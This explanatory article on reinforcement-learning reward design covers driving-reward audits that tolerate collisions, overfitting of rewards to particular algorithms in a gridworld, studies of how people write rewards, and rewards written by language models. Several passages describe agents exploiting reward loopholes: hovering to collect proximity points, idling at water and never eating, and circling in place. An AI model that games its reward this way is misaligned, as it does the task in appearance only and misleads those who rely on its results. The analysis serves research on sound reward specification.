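In Isele and colleagues' reward function, the car gains 1 for crossing the intersection, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second step. The auditors assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and covers six lane widths, about 20 metres. Crossing successfully then returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, crashing after ten steps returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1.

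p / (1 − p) = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 1) = 9.1 / 1.8 ≈ 5.06

This gives p = 0.8349, so crossing has a higher expected reward than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. At that crash rate, the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02, or about 0.11 km, per collision.

LeTS-Drive has a stricter reward. It subtracts 0.1 per 100-millisecond step, another 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Cai and colleagues report that their best algorithm averages 29.6 seconds and 18.2 decelerations per trip. The auditors use these averages and assume a 40-metre route because the maps measure 40 metres on each side. A successful trip returns −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42, and staying parked for the full two-minute limit returns −120.

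For the crash, the appendix prints a return of −515.71, which doesn't follow from the formula. Half a trip costs 15.71 points, so the printed figure leaves 500 for the collision, the penalty for a car that is standing still. At the trip's average speed of 40 / 29.6 ≈ 1.35 m/s, the penalty is 1,000 × (1.826 + 0.5), or about 2,326, and the crash returns about −2,342. The printed indifference point is nevertheless right:

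p / (1 − p) = (−120 + 2,342) / (−31.42 + 120) ≈ 25.1

This gives p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km per collision, matching the appendix. A crash return of −515.71 would give p = 0.817 and only 0.2 km per collision, so the auditors evidently calculated with the correct return and misprinted it.

### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 50 to 60 travel the farthest between collisions, and drivers aged 16 and 17 travel the shortest distance. They also estimate the distance for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by assuming that driving at or above the legal alcohol limit multiplies the normal risk by 37. They treat the sober and drunk teenagers as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, because it allows teenagers of this age to drive sober but not drunk.

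All nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked even for a car that crashes more often than a drunk teenager. LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine, but it would still favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. That multiple implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for a drunk teenager and about 75,000 km for a sober one. The auditors add that one of the nine rewards comes from a racing game and should not be judged by real-world standards.

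The comparison is loose in other ways too. Many minor collisions are never reported to police, while a simulator registers every contact. A 20-metre intersection or a street full of pedestrians is also more dangerous per metre than an ordinary drive. But even if every collision happened at an intersection and the teenager crossed only one per kilometre, 2,000 km per collision would mean one crash in 2,000 crossings, whereas under the intersection reward, crossing is still worthwhile with one crash in six.

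The formula can also be solved for the collision penalty that a stricter standard would need. For CARLA's reward to break even at 1,000 km per collision on 1 km routes, p / (1 − p) must be 999.5. A successful trip gains 1,003 points, so the crash return must be about −1,002,500. The car has collected 501 points before the collision penalty, so the penalty must be about 1,003,000. It is about a million points because the reward gives one point per metre and 1,000 km is a million metres. On the auditors' damage scale, the weight on collisions would have to be about 50 billion times larger, or two million times larger if the damage is in newton-seconds. A standard of 1,000 km per collision is still only half the distance per collision in the drunk teenager's record.

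An indifference point shows which policies score above staying parked, but a trained agent may drive much more safely than that point. LeTS-Drive collided in 0.2% of about 1,000 simulated trips, or roughly once every 20 km, which is twenty times safer than its reward's indifference point. This estimate is rough because it is based on only about two collisions.

### Assumptions that change the answer

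The auditors invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold, and most do. Path length barely affects CARLA. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' routes average between 100 and 770 metres, depending on the task and town, and the penalty for 1,000 km per collision stays between 1.00 and 1.03 million across that range because the reward grows with the distance driven. LeTS-Drive is more sensitive to path length because the auditors also use it to calculate the speed at impact. A 20-metre route gives 0.2 km per collision and a 60-metre route gives 3.1 km, both far below the drunk teenage driver's 2,000 km.

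Discounting has a modest effect on the intersection reward. At the paper's γ of 0.99, the returns for the crash, the parked car and success become about −9.23, −0.63 and 0.64. Offsetting each crash takes 6.7 successes, up from 5.06, and the distance rises from 0.11 to roughly 0.14 km. Discounting improves the return for staying parked because most of the penalty comes in later steps, which count for less.

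For CARLA, with its likely γ of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the crash returns about 161 and success about 169, so the crash still beats staying parked. A collision 300 steps ahead counts for only 5% of its penalty, and the penalty needed for 1,000 km per collision rises to about 3.4 million. With CIRL's lower γ of 0.9, the crash and the successful drive both return 600 from the start of the trip, differing by less than a billionth of a point. An agent trained on this reward has a reason to avoid a collision a second away, but practically none to take account of one half a minute away. All seven rewards still fail the test at their own papers' discount factors.

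The time limit matters more. The auditors use Isele and colleagues' 20-second limit. With the 60-second limit for blocked views, p falls to 0.65, so driving scores as well as staying parked even if about one trip in three ends in a crash. Without a limit, both rewards that passed would eventually fail, because staying parked scores worse than crashing after about three and a half minutes at the intersection and after 39 minutes in LeTS-Drive, where the limit does not officially end the episode.

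Isele and colleagues' results show that such tolerance affects which policies score best. With 30-metre obstacles, they compared a rule based on time to collision, tuned to avoid all collisions, with a learned policy that could creep forward for a better view. The rule reached the goal in 84.1% of trials, taking 28.6 seconds on average, and ran out of time in the rest. The learned policy succeeded in 92.8%, taking 11.7 seconds, and crashed in 7.1%. If each crash happens halfway through a crossing, these averages give an expected return of about −0.84 for the rule and −0.35 for the learned policy. The learned policy therefore scores higher under this reward, even though it crashes on one trip in fourteen and the rule never crashes. Raising the collision penalty from 10 to above 17 would reverse the order.

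One of the seven failures, that of Wang's reward, depends on the hard-to-defend assumption that the car's desired speed is 60 km/h. The parked car loses 3,711 points mainly because the auditors penalize it at every step for missing that speed. If the agent instead sets its desired speed below about 21 km/h, staying parked scores higher than crashing. Below about 17 km/h, staying parked also scores higher than arriving, so the reward would pass the preference test only because it favours not driving at all.

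Some newer reward terms could also favor staying parked. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for every time step without a collision. A parked car collects such a bonus until time runs out, while a car that arrives quickly stops collecting it. An auditor should therefore check that a crash scores below staying parked and that staying parked scores below a successful trip.

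### Whether a realistic penalty would stop the agent from driving

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection to their test that an agent needs a lenient collision penalty in order to learn. An agent crashes often early in training. If the penalty is very large, the agent will learn, correctly, that it drives too badly for moving to be worth the risk, and it will stop. It then collects no more driving experience and never improves.

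In CARLA's busiest task, under training conditions, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' agent averaged 0.42 km between collisions with static objects, 0.58 km between collisions with cars and 17.8 km between collisions with pedestrians, or about one collision every 240 metres overall. If the reward is one point per metre, any collision penalty above roughly 240 points would make staying parked better than driving as this agent did after training. A penalty based on the standard of 1,000 km per collision would be a million points. Training amounted to about 12 days of driving, or around 5,600 km at 20 km/h, and a car that met the standard would crash only five or six times over that distance.

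The auditors reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy or use explicit, rigorous reward shaping. They add that whether a penalty stops the agent from driving depends on how well it currently drives. A penalty that suits a beginner is too lenient once the agent improves, but the reward function is supposed to define the task and should not change with the agent's skill. They propose setting the true collision weight to reflect acceptable risk, then starting training with a much smaller weight and gradually raising it to the true value. The temporary weights count as shaping, and because the shaping ends, the best policies are those of the true reward.

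The argument about what the reward should define is sound, but training can still fail. If the weight rises faster than the agent's skill, the agent can still end up parked. A better starting policy helps, but only to a limited extent. In the same CARLA task, an agent trained to imitate recorded driving went about 1.5 km between collisions, so parking would become the better choice at a penalty of around 1,500. LeTS-Drive offers some support, since it combined the strictest reward in the sample with a 99.8% success rate. It learned first from an existing planner and then used search to improve on it, so it did not have to learn to drive by crashing. But under its reward, driving breaks even with parking at only about one kilometre per collision.

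Knox and colleagues list a practical demonstration as future work. CaRL deliberately uses a small collision penalty, so it does not provide that demonstration for realistic penalties.

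## Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm that fail with another

A reward function that works well with one training method can fail with another. The shaped reward in the CaRL experiments, for example, failed with larger batches. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how common such failures are by training agents on thousands of reward functions for one small task.

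### The Hungry Thirsty domain

The task, adapted from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, takes place on a 6 × 6 grid with some walls. For each new agent, the program places food in one random corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and in each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only while the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 per step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so under a good policy the agent eats until thirst returns, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

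The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers, [a, b, c, d], describe it completely:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The task metric is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Setting b above a is shaping, because it rewards the agent for drinking before it has eaten. If b is too high, the agent gets the most reward by standing at the water and never eating.

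### What counts as overfitting

Booth and colleagues apply the idea of overfitting to reward functions. In supervised learning, a model overfits when it fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. In their analogy, the reward function corresponds to the model and learning contexts correspond to the data. A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment without its reward function.

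Let D₁ be the contexts in which someone tuned a reward and D a wider range of contexts. Write E[M; r, D] for the expected task metric M of agents that train on reward r in contexts from D. Then a reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists such that

E[M; r₁, D₁] > E[M; r₂, D₁]

E[M; r₁, D] < E[M; r₂, D]

In words, r₁ produces better agents than r₂ where the designer tuned it but worse agents across the wider range. The definition sets no minimum size for either difference. Whether a reward counts as overfit also depends on what D includes, so a reward can be overfit relative to four algorithms but not relative to two of them.

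### The experiments

The larger experiment used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. Booth and colleagues set a, b, c and d each to one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards under which being hungry but not thirsty is rewarded at least as much as both states without hunger, and kept 5,196. The rule as printed would leave only 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, so they probably ran a looser filter. They then varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which sets how far each new experience moves an estimate.

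The other experiment compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN replaces the table with a network and learns from a store of past experience. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, using only recent experience. Training each agent with these algorithms takes minutes, so this experiment used only 107 rewards, which experts had written in a separate study of human designers. These rewards encode the task at least in easy layouts.

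For every reward and context, the researchers trained ten agents and averaged their scores. An agent's score is the task metric summed over all of training, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same policy late. Training lasted 2,000 episodes when they varied the settings and 5,000 when they varied the algorithm.

To compare two contexts, they ranked the rewards by score in each and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of reward pairs that are in the same order in both contexts minus the share in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The last column below converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

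| Rewards | Contexts compared | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
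| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

Knowing which of two rewards works better with DDQN is about as useful as a coin toss for predicting which works better with A2C. Agreement was highest between PPO and A2C, the two most similar algorithms. They were also the only pair with the same best reward, which was the task metric itself.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

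The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] produced the most striking result, scoring 232,055 with DDQN (about 46 steps without hunger per episode) and 107 with A2C (one such step in every 47 episodes). Booth and colleagues then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The midpoints of the intervals they report are about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, so the ratio fell from more than 2,000 to about nine. The difference is still large and statistically significant. Some shrinkage was likely, because they had picked this reward for having one of the widest gaps, and an extreme result from ten agents is usually partly due to luck.

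Much of that luck probably comes from the layout. On this grid the water can be 5 to 16 steps from the food. By a rough calculation, a perfect agent can avoid hunger for nearly 80 of the 200 steps in the closest layout but only about 20 in the farthest, where it usually gets thirsty again on the way to the food. In the farthest layout this reward also stops encoding the task, because standing at the water earns nearly 0.2 per step while trips to the food average about 0.13, so an A2C agent that never ate there would have been maximising its return.

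This makes the low values of tau hard to interpret. If many rewards work about equally well, ten agents per reward are too few to rank them reliably, and two rankings would disagree even under identical conditions. Booth and colleagues do not report the natural control, which is to rank the same rewards twice in the same context with newly trained agents. Without it, we cannot tell how far a tau of 0.07 falls below the agreement that control would show.

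Changing the discount factor changes the task as well as the learning. A reward with b slightly too high may favour walking to distant food at γ = 0.99 and staying at the water at γ = 0.5. Some of the disagreement between results at different discount factors may come from rewards like this, which describe different tasks at the two values.

Neither noise nor a changed task explains everything, however. Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme rewards 1,000 times, and two of these show a clean effect. The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] looks different, but it pays more only when the agent has just eaten and is not thirsty, and whether thirst returns at that moment is pure chance. On average, then, each meal adds the same amount to the return, and both rewards rank policies exactly as the task metric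 does. Their average scores, taken from the midpoints of the published intervals, were:

| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 107,000 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 13,000 | 94,000 |

A likely reason is the size of the values Q-learning must estimate. Losing 1 point per step forever has a discounted value of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the estimates start near zero, the action the agent has tried least looks best, so the agent keeps switching between actions until the estimates have fallen far enough. At γ = 0.99 this could use up most of the 2,000 episodes. With longer training, the two rewards might well produce equally good policies, so the experiment shows a difference in learning speed but perhaps not in the final policy.

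The first reward in the table, which ranked highest at γ = 0.99 in the original ranking, could have been used at all three discount factors. When retrained, it matched the top-ranked reward for γ = 0.5 and clearly beat the one for γ = 0.8. It was less robust to the learning rate. At α = 0.05 it scored about 98,000, against 87,000 for [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05], but at α = 0.25 it scored about 54,000 against 77,000. These two rewards also rank policies identically, so neither describes the task better, and the choice between them depends entirely on the learning rate.

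### Comparing algorithms on a shared reward

Suppose a team adjusts a reward until its new algorithm works, then runs an older algorithm on the same reward as a baseline. The comparison is unfair because the team fitted the reward only to the new algorithm, even though both algorithms face the same problem. Booth and colleagues point out that ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps, have the same weakness. If the team tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it only because the reward no longer fits the algorithm.

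They recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm. Researchers could then tune the training reward separately for each algorithm, ideally with equal effort, and compare the results on the task metric. This takes more computing time. It also requires a task metric that everyone accepts, which exists for a gridworld but may not for a walking robot.

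Two robotics papers from 2026 disagree on whether PPO outperforms SAC and TD3, two algorithms that reuse stored experience. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for simulated walking, trained all three on one humanoid with the same reward and settings file. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080, which is one of the stated reasons for making PPO the benchmark's default. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) uses a version of TD3 by default. In its comparison, agents trained with TD3 or SAC ran about 100 metres in ten seconds, and those trained with PPO ran about 60. Each default algorithm may simply suit its task, but because each comparison used only one reward, the results can't show whether the algorithm was better for the task or the reward fit it better.

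Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, repeated their comparison with a second reward. They trained a simulated two-armed space robot to bring both hands to their targets. SAC succeeded in 78.6% of test episodes and PPO in 7.4%, but PPO had the higher return, 1,424 against 347, so comparing returns alone would have ranked the algorithms wrongly. The PPO agents hovered a few centimetres from the targets and collected about 2.5 points per step for being close, so 120 steps of hovering earned as much as the single bonus of 300 for finishing.

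The two algorithms also used different discount factors, 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC. Hovering forever at 2.5 points per step is worth about 250 points with PPO's discount factor and 83 with SAC's, so it was a much stronger alternative to the bonus under PPO. But retraining PPO at 0.97 did not help. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the same random seed at 0.99. The researchers then switched to a potential-based reward that gives nothing for hovering. SAC's success rate fell from 84% to 54% and PPO's from 10% to zero. These controls used only one seed, but SAC did better than PPO under both rewards, which is better evidence for that ranking than either reward could give alone.

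### Evidence from larger environments

No one seems to have repeated the full 2023 experiment in a larger domain. The closest parallel is a medical application in *Machine Intelligence on the Edge* (2025), which trained agents to locate patterns in heart signals and measured success by the F-1 score, which accounts for both missed patterns and false alarms. Its usual reward adds 10 for each correct detection and subtracts 5 for each error of either kind. When the researchers used the F-1 score itself as the reward, PPO learned more slowly and less stably but finished about as well. SAC's score fell by more than 0.35, to about 0.6, a failure that a designer testing only PPO would have missed.

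In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot with PPO and with FastTD3, their faster version of TD3, using two rewards. They believed earlier researchers had tuned the first reward for PPO. The robot walked naturally when trained on it with PPO, but with FastTD3 its arm movements were too abrupt for the policy to be used on a real robot. The second reward had stronger penalties, which gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but PPO learned slowly on it and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. They judged the gaits by eye and gave no scores for these comparisons. The abrupt arm movements may also have come from a gap in the original reward that PPO did not exploit, in which case the stronger penalties corrected a flaw in the reward as well as adapting it to FastTD3.

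When a reward works with one algorithm and fails with another, the reward is not always at fault. SAC had lagged behind PPO when thousands of simulated robots train in parallel, and a researcher who saw only those results could easily have concluded that the rewards were overfit to PPO. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) traced the problem to the implementation: poorly chosen action ranges, time limits that the algorithm treated as real failures, and rewards that took too long to influence earlier decisions. The paper reports that after these were corrected, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots with PPO's reward functions unchanged. The blog post *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* also attributes SAC's failures to overlooked details of task design and implementation.

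## What people do when they write a reward function

Most designers adjust a reward function by trial and error, watching how trained agents behave, and this fits the reward to the algorithm used to train those agents. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one.

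The same paper states that all the publications in the driving audit reported designing rewards by trial and error. In his slides, Knox, who worked on both studies, limits this claim to the eight of the nineteen teams that described their process.

Survey respondents also reported how they judge a reward while they are changing it. Eighteen watched the agent after training, 15 plotted some measure of performance and six plotted the return. Only two scored example trajectories, although this test takes little effort and exposed flaws in most of the driving rewards. Fifteen respondents had started from a reward function that someone else had written, so a flaw in a published reward can spread to projects whose researchers never examined it.

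Seven respondents had seen an agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it. This fits the guess in the driving audit that trial and error removes blatant loopholes before publication. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and such a change can easily suit one algorithm but not another.

### Thirty people and one small task

Surveys depend on memory, so Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld in which an agent must drink before it can eat. In hour-long sessions, participants worked in a notebook of text and runnable code and thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. They chose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. As an agent trained, the notebook plotted the task metric, the return and a map of where the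 agent spent its time.

After 55 minutes, each participant submitted the best combination they had tried. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose submissions produced the best agents received another $10. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two participants tried just one. Twenty-nine of the 30 (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

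About half the participants named a specific error before changing their reward. One realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty also penalises the walk back to the water. Others guessed, such as participant P28, who reasoned about three of the four values but said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

### Rewards that are valid in some layouts

To test a submitted reward, the researchers used value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy for that reward directly from the rules of the environment, so the result doesn't depend on whether a learning algorithm succeeds. They ran this policy for 100 episodes and compared the number of steps it spent without hunger with the number for the best policy under the task metric. If the numbers matched, the reward was valid for that layout.

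| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The test used each participant's own discount factor, so a few failures may come from heavy discounting rather than the four reward values. Even so, more than half of the participants submitted a specification that was wrong in some layouts, although the task had only four numbers to set.

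Trial and error is a poor way to find this kind of mistake. The program placed food and water at random for each new agent, putting them in opposite corners a third of the time, so someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing such a layout. The bonus may also have contributed. It depended on how well one agent did over all of training, so a participant could reasonably gamble on a reward that trained agents quickly in most layouts and failed in the rest.

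### Scoring states one at a time

Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to participants ranking the four states by how good each one seemed, which 25 of the 30 did. P25 gave the highest value, 1, to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest, −1, to being both. P25 judged that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry.

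An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so the time it can spend in a state matters as much as the state's value. An agent can stay hungry but not thirsty for nearly the whole episode by standing at the water and drinking whenever thirst returns. It can be free of both only while it is eating, which lasts about nine steps per visit to the food. Being thirsty but not hungry lasts a single step, because a thirsty agent cannot eat. Only nine participants (30%) mentioned rewards adding up or how often an agent would visit a state.

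P23 submitted a reward function that gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was only thirsty, and 1.0 when it was neither. The function was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite corners. A rough calculation that ignores discounting and the time limit shows why.

If the agent stays at the water, it has a 0.1 chance of thirst per step, so it averages ten steps without thirst for each thirsty one. Its average reward is (10 × 0.5 − 0.05) / 11 = 0.45 per step.

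Now suppose the agent fetches food. After each drink it sets out for the food, turns back if it becomes thirsty on the way, and otherwise eats until it is thirsty again. It reaches food nine steps away without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and food three steps away 73% of the time. The table shows how many steps the agent spends in each state during an average round, from one drink to the next.

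| State | P23's reward | Staying at the water | Fetching food, 3 steps away | Fetching food, 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Only hungry | 0.5 | 10 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Only thirsty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Steps per round | | 11 | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Points per round | | 4.95 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| **Points per step** | | **0.45** | **0.62** | **0.39** |

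The agent should therefore fetch food that is three steps away, but at nine steps it earns more by standing at the water and never eating. The two plans earn the same reward when the food is between six and seven steps away. By the same estimate, lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0.3 would make fetching food the better plan at nine steps too.

P23 was one of the few participants who recognized the danger of giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. During the session, P23 said this was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's submitted reward function includes such a reward. Knowing about the problem was evidently not enough without a way to work out how large the value could safely be.

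The step counts in the table also apply to other rewards. Booth and colleagues state that the best policy under P25's reward is to keep drinking forever. This is clearly right when the food is nine steps away, because staying earns about 0.18 per step and fetching food loses 0.08. But when the food is three steps away, fetching it earns 0.32, so the statement would hold only if P25 had also chosen a low discount factor.

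The link between ranking states and invalid rewards depends on how the researchers interpreted the transcripts. They labelled every statement and grouped the 990 labels into broader themes. Ranking states did not always lead to an invalid reward. Only five participants did not rank the states, so at least nine of the 14 whose rewards were valid in both kinds of layout did rank them. The notebook may have encouraged ranking, because participants had to enter one number per state and could not reward an event such as a meal.

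Designers who were free to write any formula have also made this mistake. In the driving rewards that favour crashing over staying parked, a collision penalty of 10 or 100 is small compared with the reward for a whole trip, though it may look severe compared with the reward for a single step.

Knox asks in his slides whether the word "reward" is part of the problem, and recommends choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. For example, if an agent gets 1 for winning a game and nothing otherwise, its expected return is the probability of winning. The sum of the task metric in Hungry Thirsty also has a plain meaning, the number of steps without hunger. The sum of P23's rewards mixes meals, drinks and waiting time, and it is hard to tell what an agent that maximises it will do.

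### Did the participants overfit?

Many participants kept changing their reward after finding a valid one. To see whether this made the rewards worse, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in easy layouts. They trained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward beat the final one by 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is an average of four more steps without hunger per episode. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted.

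P20 had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is very close to the earlier one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, so P20 had mainly changed the scale, and DDQN seems to have performed poorly at the larger scale. The submitted reward also produced one of the widest performance gaps between PPO and A2C in the study's experiments.

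The 68% figure is less reliable than the validity results. The test did not use the algorithm and settings that each participant had used, so it cannot show that the final reward worked better under those conditions, as the paper's definition of overfitting requires. Some participants may have picked a worse reward. The criterion is also easy to meet by chance, because a typical participant had about three earlier rewards, which gives nine comparisons across the three algorithms, and each score is again a noisy average over only ten agents.

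A stricter version compares average scores across all three algorithms, and by that measure 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. One of them, P28, submitted [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] after trying [−1, −0.1, 0, 1]. The earlier reward function scored 35,367, about four times the submitted one's 8,793. But the average reward per step under the two functions differs by at most about 0.05, both when the agent fetches food and when it stays at the water, so some of the gap in scores may well be luck.

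### Who took part

The paper calls its participants experts, though they needed only to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, all from four American research universities. Engineers who design rewards professionally might do better.

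An hour is also much less time than a research team would spend. But participants had advantages that researchers usually lack. The task had an agreed metric, which the notebook plotted for them, and agents trained quickly enough to allow several attempts. A driving reward has many more terms and no agreed metric, so it can go wrong in more ways and the errors are harder to notice.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to other tasks, since even a modest change to this one made a considerable difference. On the larger grid, a third of participants wrote rewards that were valid with food and water in opposite corners, compared with more than half on the smaller grid. The kind of mistake probably does carry over, since it also appears in published driving rewards. Booth and colleagues point to a parallel among non-experts. In earlier work by Knox and Peter Stone, people who trained an agent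 by giving it feedback also judged its immediate behaviour and largely ignored how the feedback would add up.

### Goals compared with rewards

If people find it hard to reason about sums, they might do better by stating a goal and leaving the sums to the program. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with fifteen people, most of whom had no training in AI. The participants watched videos of three simulated tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to charge its battery. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour shown.

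A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as the suitcase being in a certain place. A reward function was a table of points for taking an action while a fact is true, such as 50 points if the robot ends the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers expected goals to be easier, but only 8 of the 45 goals (18%) were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions (47%).

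Most wrong goals included facts that were true only in the middle of the video. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot later puts it down, so no plan could satisfy the whole list. In a reward function, points for an intermediate step do less harm. Rani and colleagues then showed five new participants videos that marked when a fact stopped being true, and the difference disappeared: 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. The original difference therefore came more from the videos than from people being better at writing rewards than goals.

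In another version, 15 people did the suitcase task, giving points only for facts and not for actions. Ten of the 15 goals and ten of the 15 rewards were correct. The paper concludes that including actions had made rewards easier to write, but 67% of rewards were correct without actions, compared with 47% with them. This version also used one task instead of three, so the comparison supports no firm conclusion about actions.

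Writing rewards was more work than writing goals. In the main experiment, rewards took an average of 149 seconds to write and goals took 82. Participants rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 13 of the 15 found goals easier. A separate group of 15 read finished specifications and picked the matching video from three options. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

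These results don't contradict the gridworld study, because the tasks gave participants little opportunity to make the main error found there. The tasks involved no chance events, and Rani and colleagues note that agents could not get stuck in loops, so a participant could not accidentally write a reward that favoured waiting or circling. Rani and colleagues also used a looser standard for correctness. A reward was correct if it made the behaviour in the video one of the best available, and four of the 21 correct rewards made other behaviours equally good. Even a table of zeros is correct by this standard, since it makes every behaviour equally good.

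### Showing designers how a reward ranks trajectories

Another approach keeps the reward function and helps the designer check the total rewards it assigns to trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences among sampled trajectories. The person can also compare gambles between trajectories, as in the driving auditors' test of risk tolerance. The coefficient turns the check that only two of the 24 survey respondents had used into a single number that a designer can track while changing a reward.

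Eleven practitioners chose between reward functions in Hungry Thirsty, both with and without the coefficient to help them. With it, their success at choosing rewards that produced good agents rose by 41%, and their perceived mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. The sample is very small, and choosing a reward is easier than writing one. P23 could probably have used the coefficient to spot the problem, but only if the sampled trajectories included one with distant food, which would require someone to think of that case or sample enough layouts to include it.

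*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from choosing rewards to tuning them by hand, in a user study on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. It argues that other measures are less useful to a designer because they either require the true reward function, which the designer does not have, or give no graded signal of whether a change has helped. It concludes that the coefficient can support manual reward design.

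### Rewards written by language models

Researchers now also ask language models to write reward code, and the models make some of the same mistakes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined rewards written mostly by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, for gridworld tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1 point, so 50 steps forward earn at least as much as success. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time.

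The paper calls this reward flooding. It is the same error as P23's, a small value that looks harmless until the agent collects it many times. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment's code, such as using the wrong number for an action. This failure disappeared from the accepted rewards when the prompt fully documented the actions and data fields. The gridworld participants could not make this mistake because they only filled in four values.

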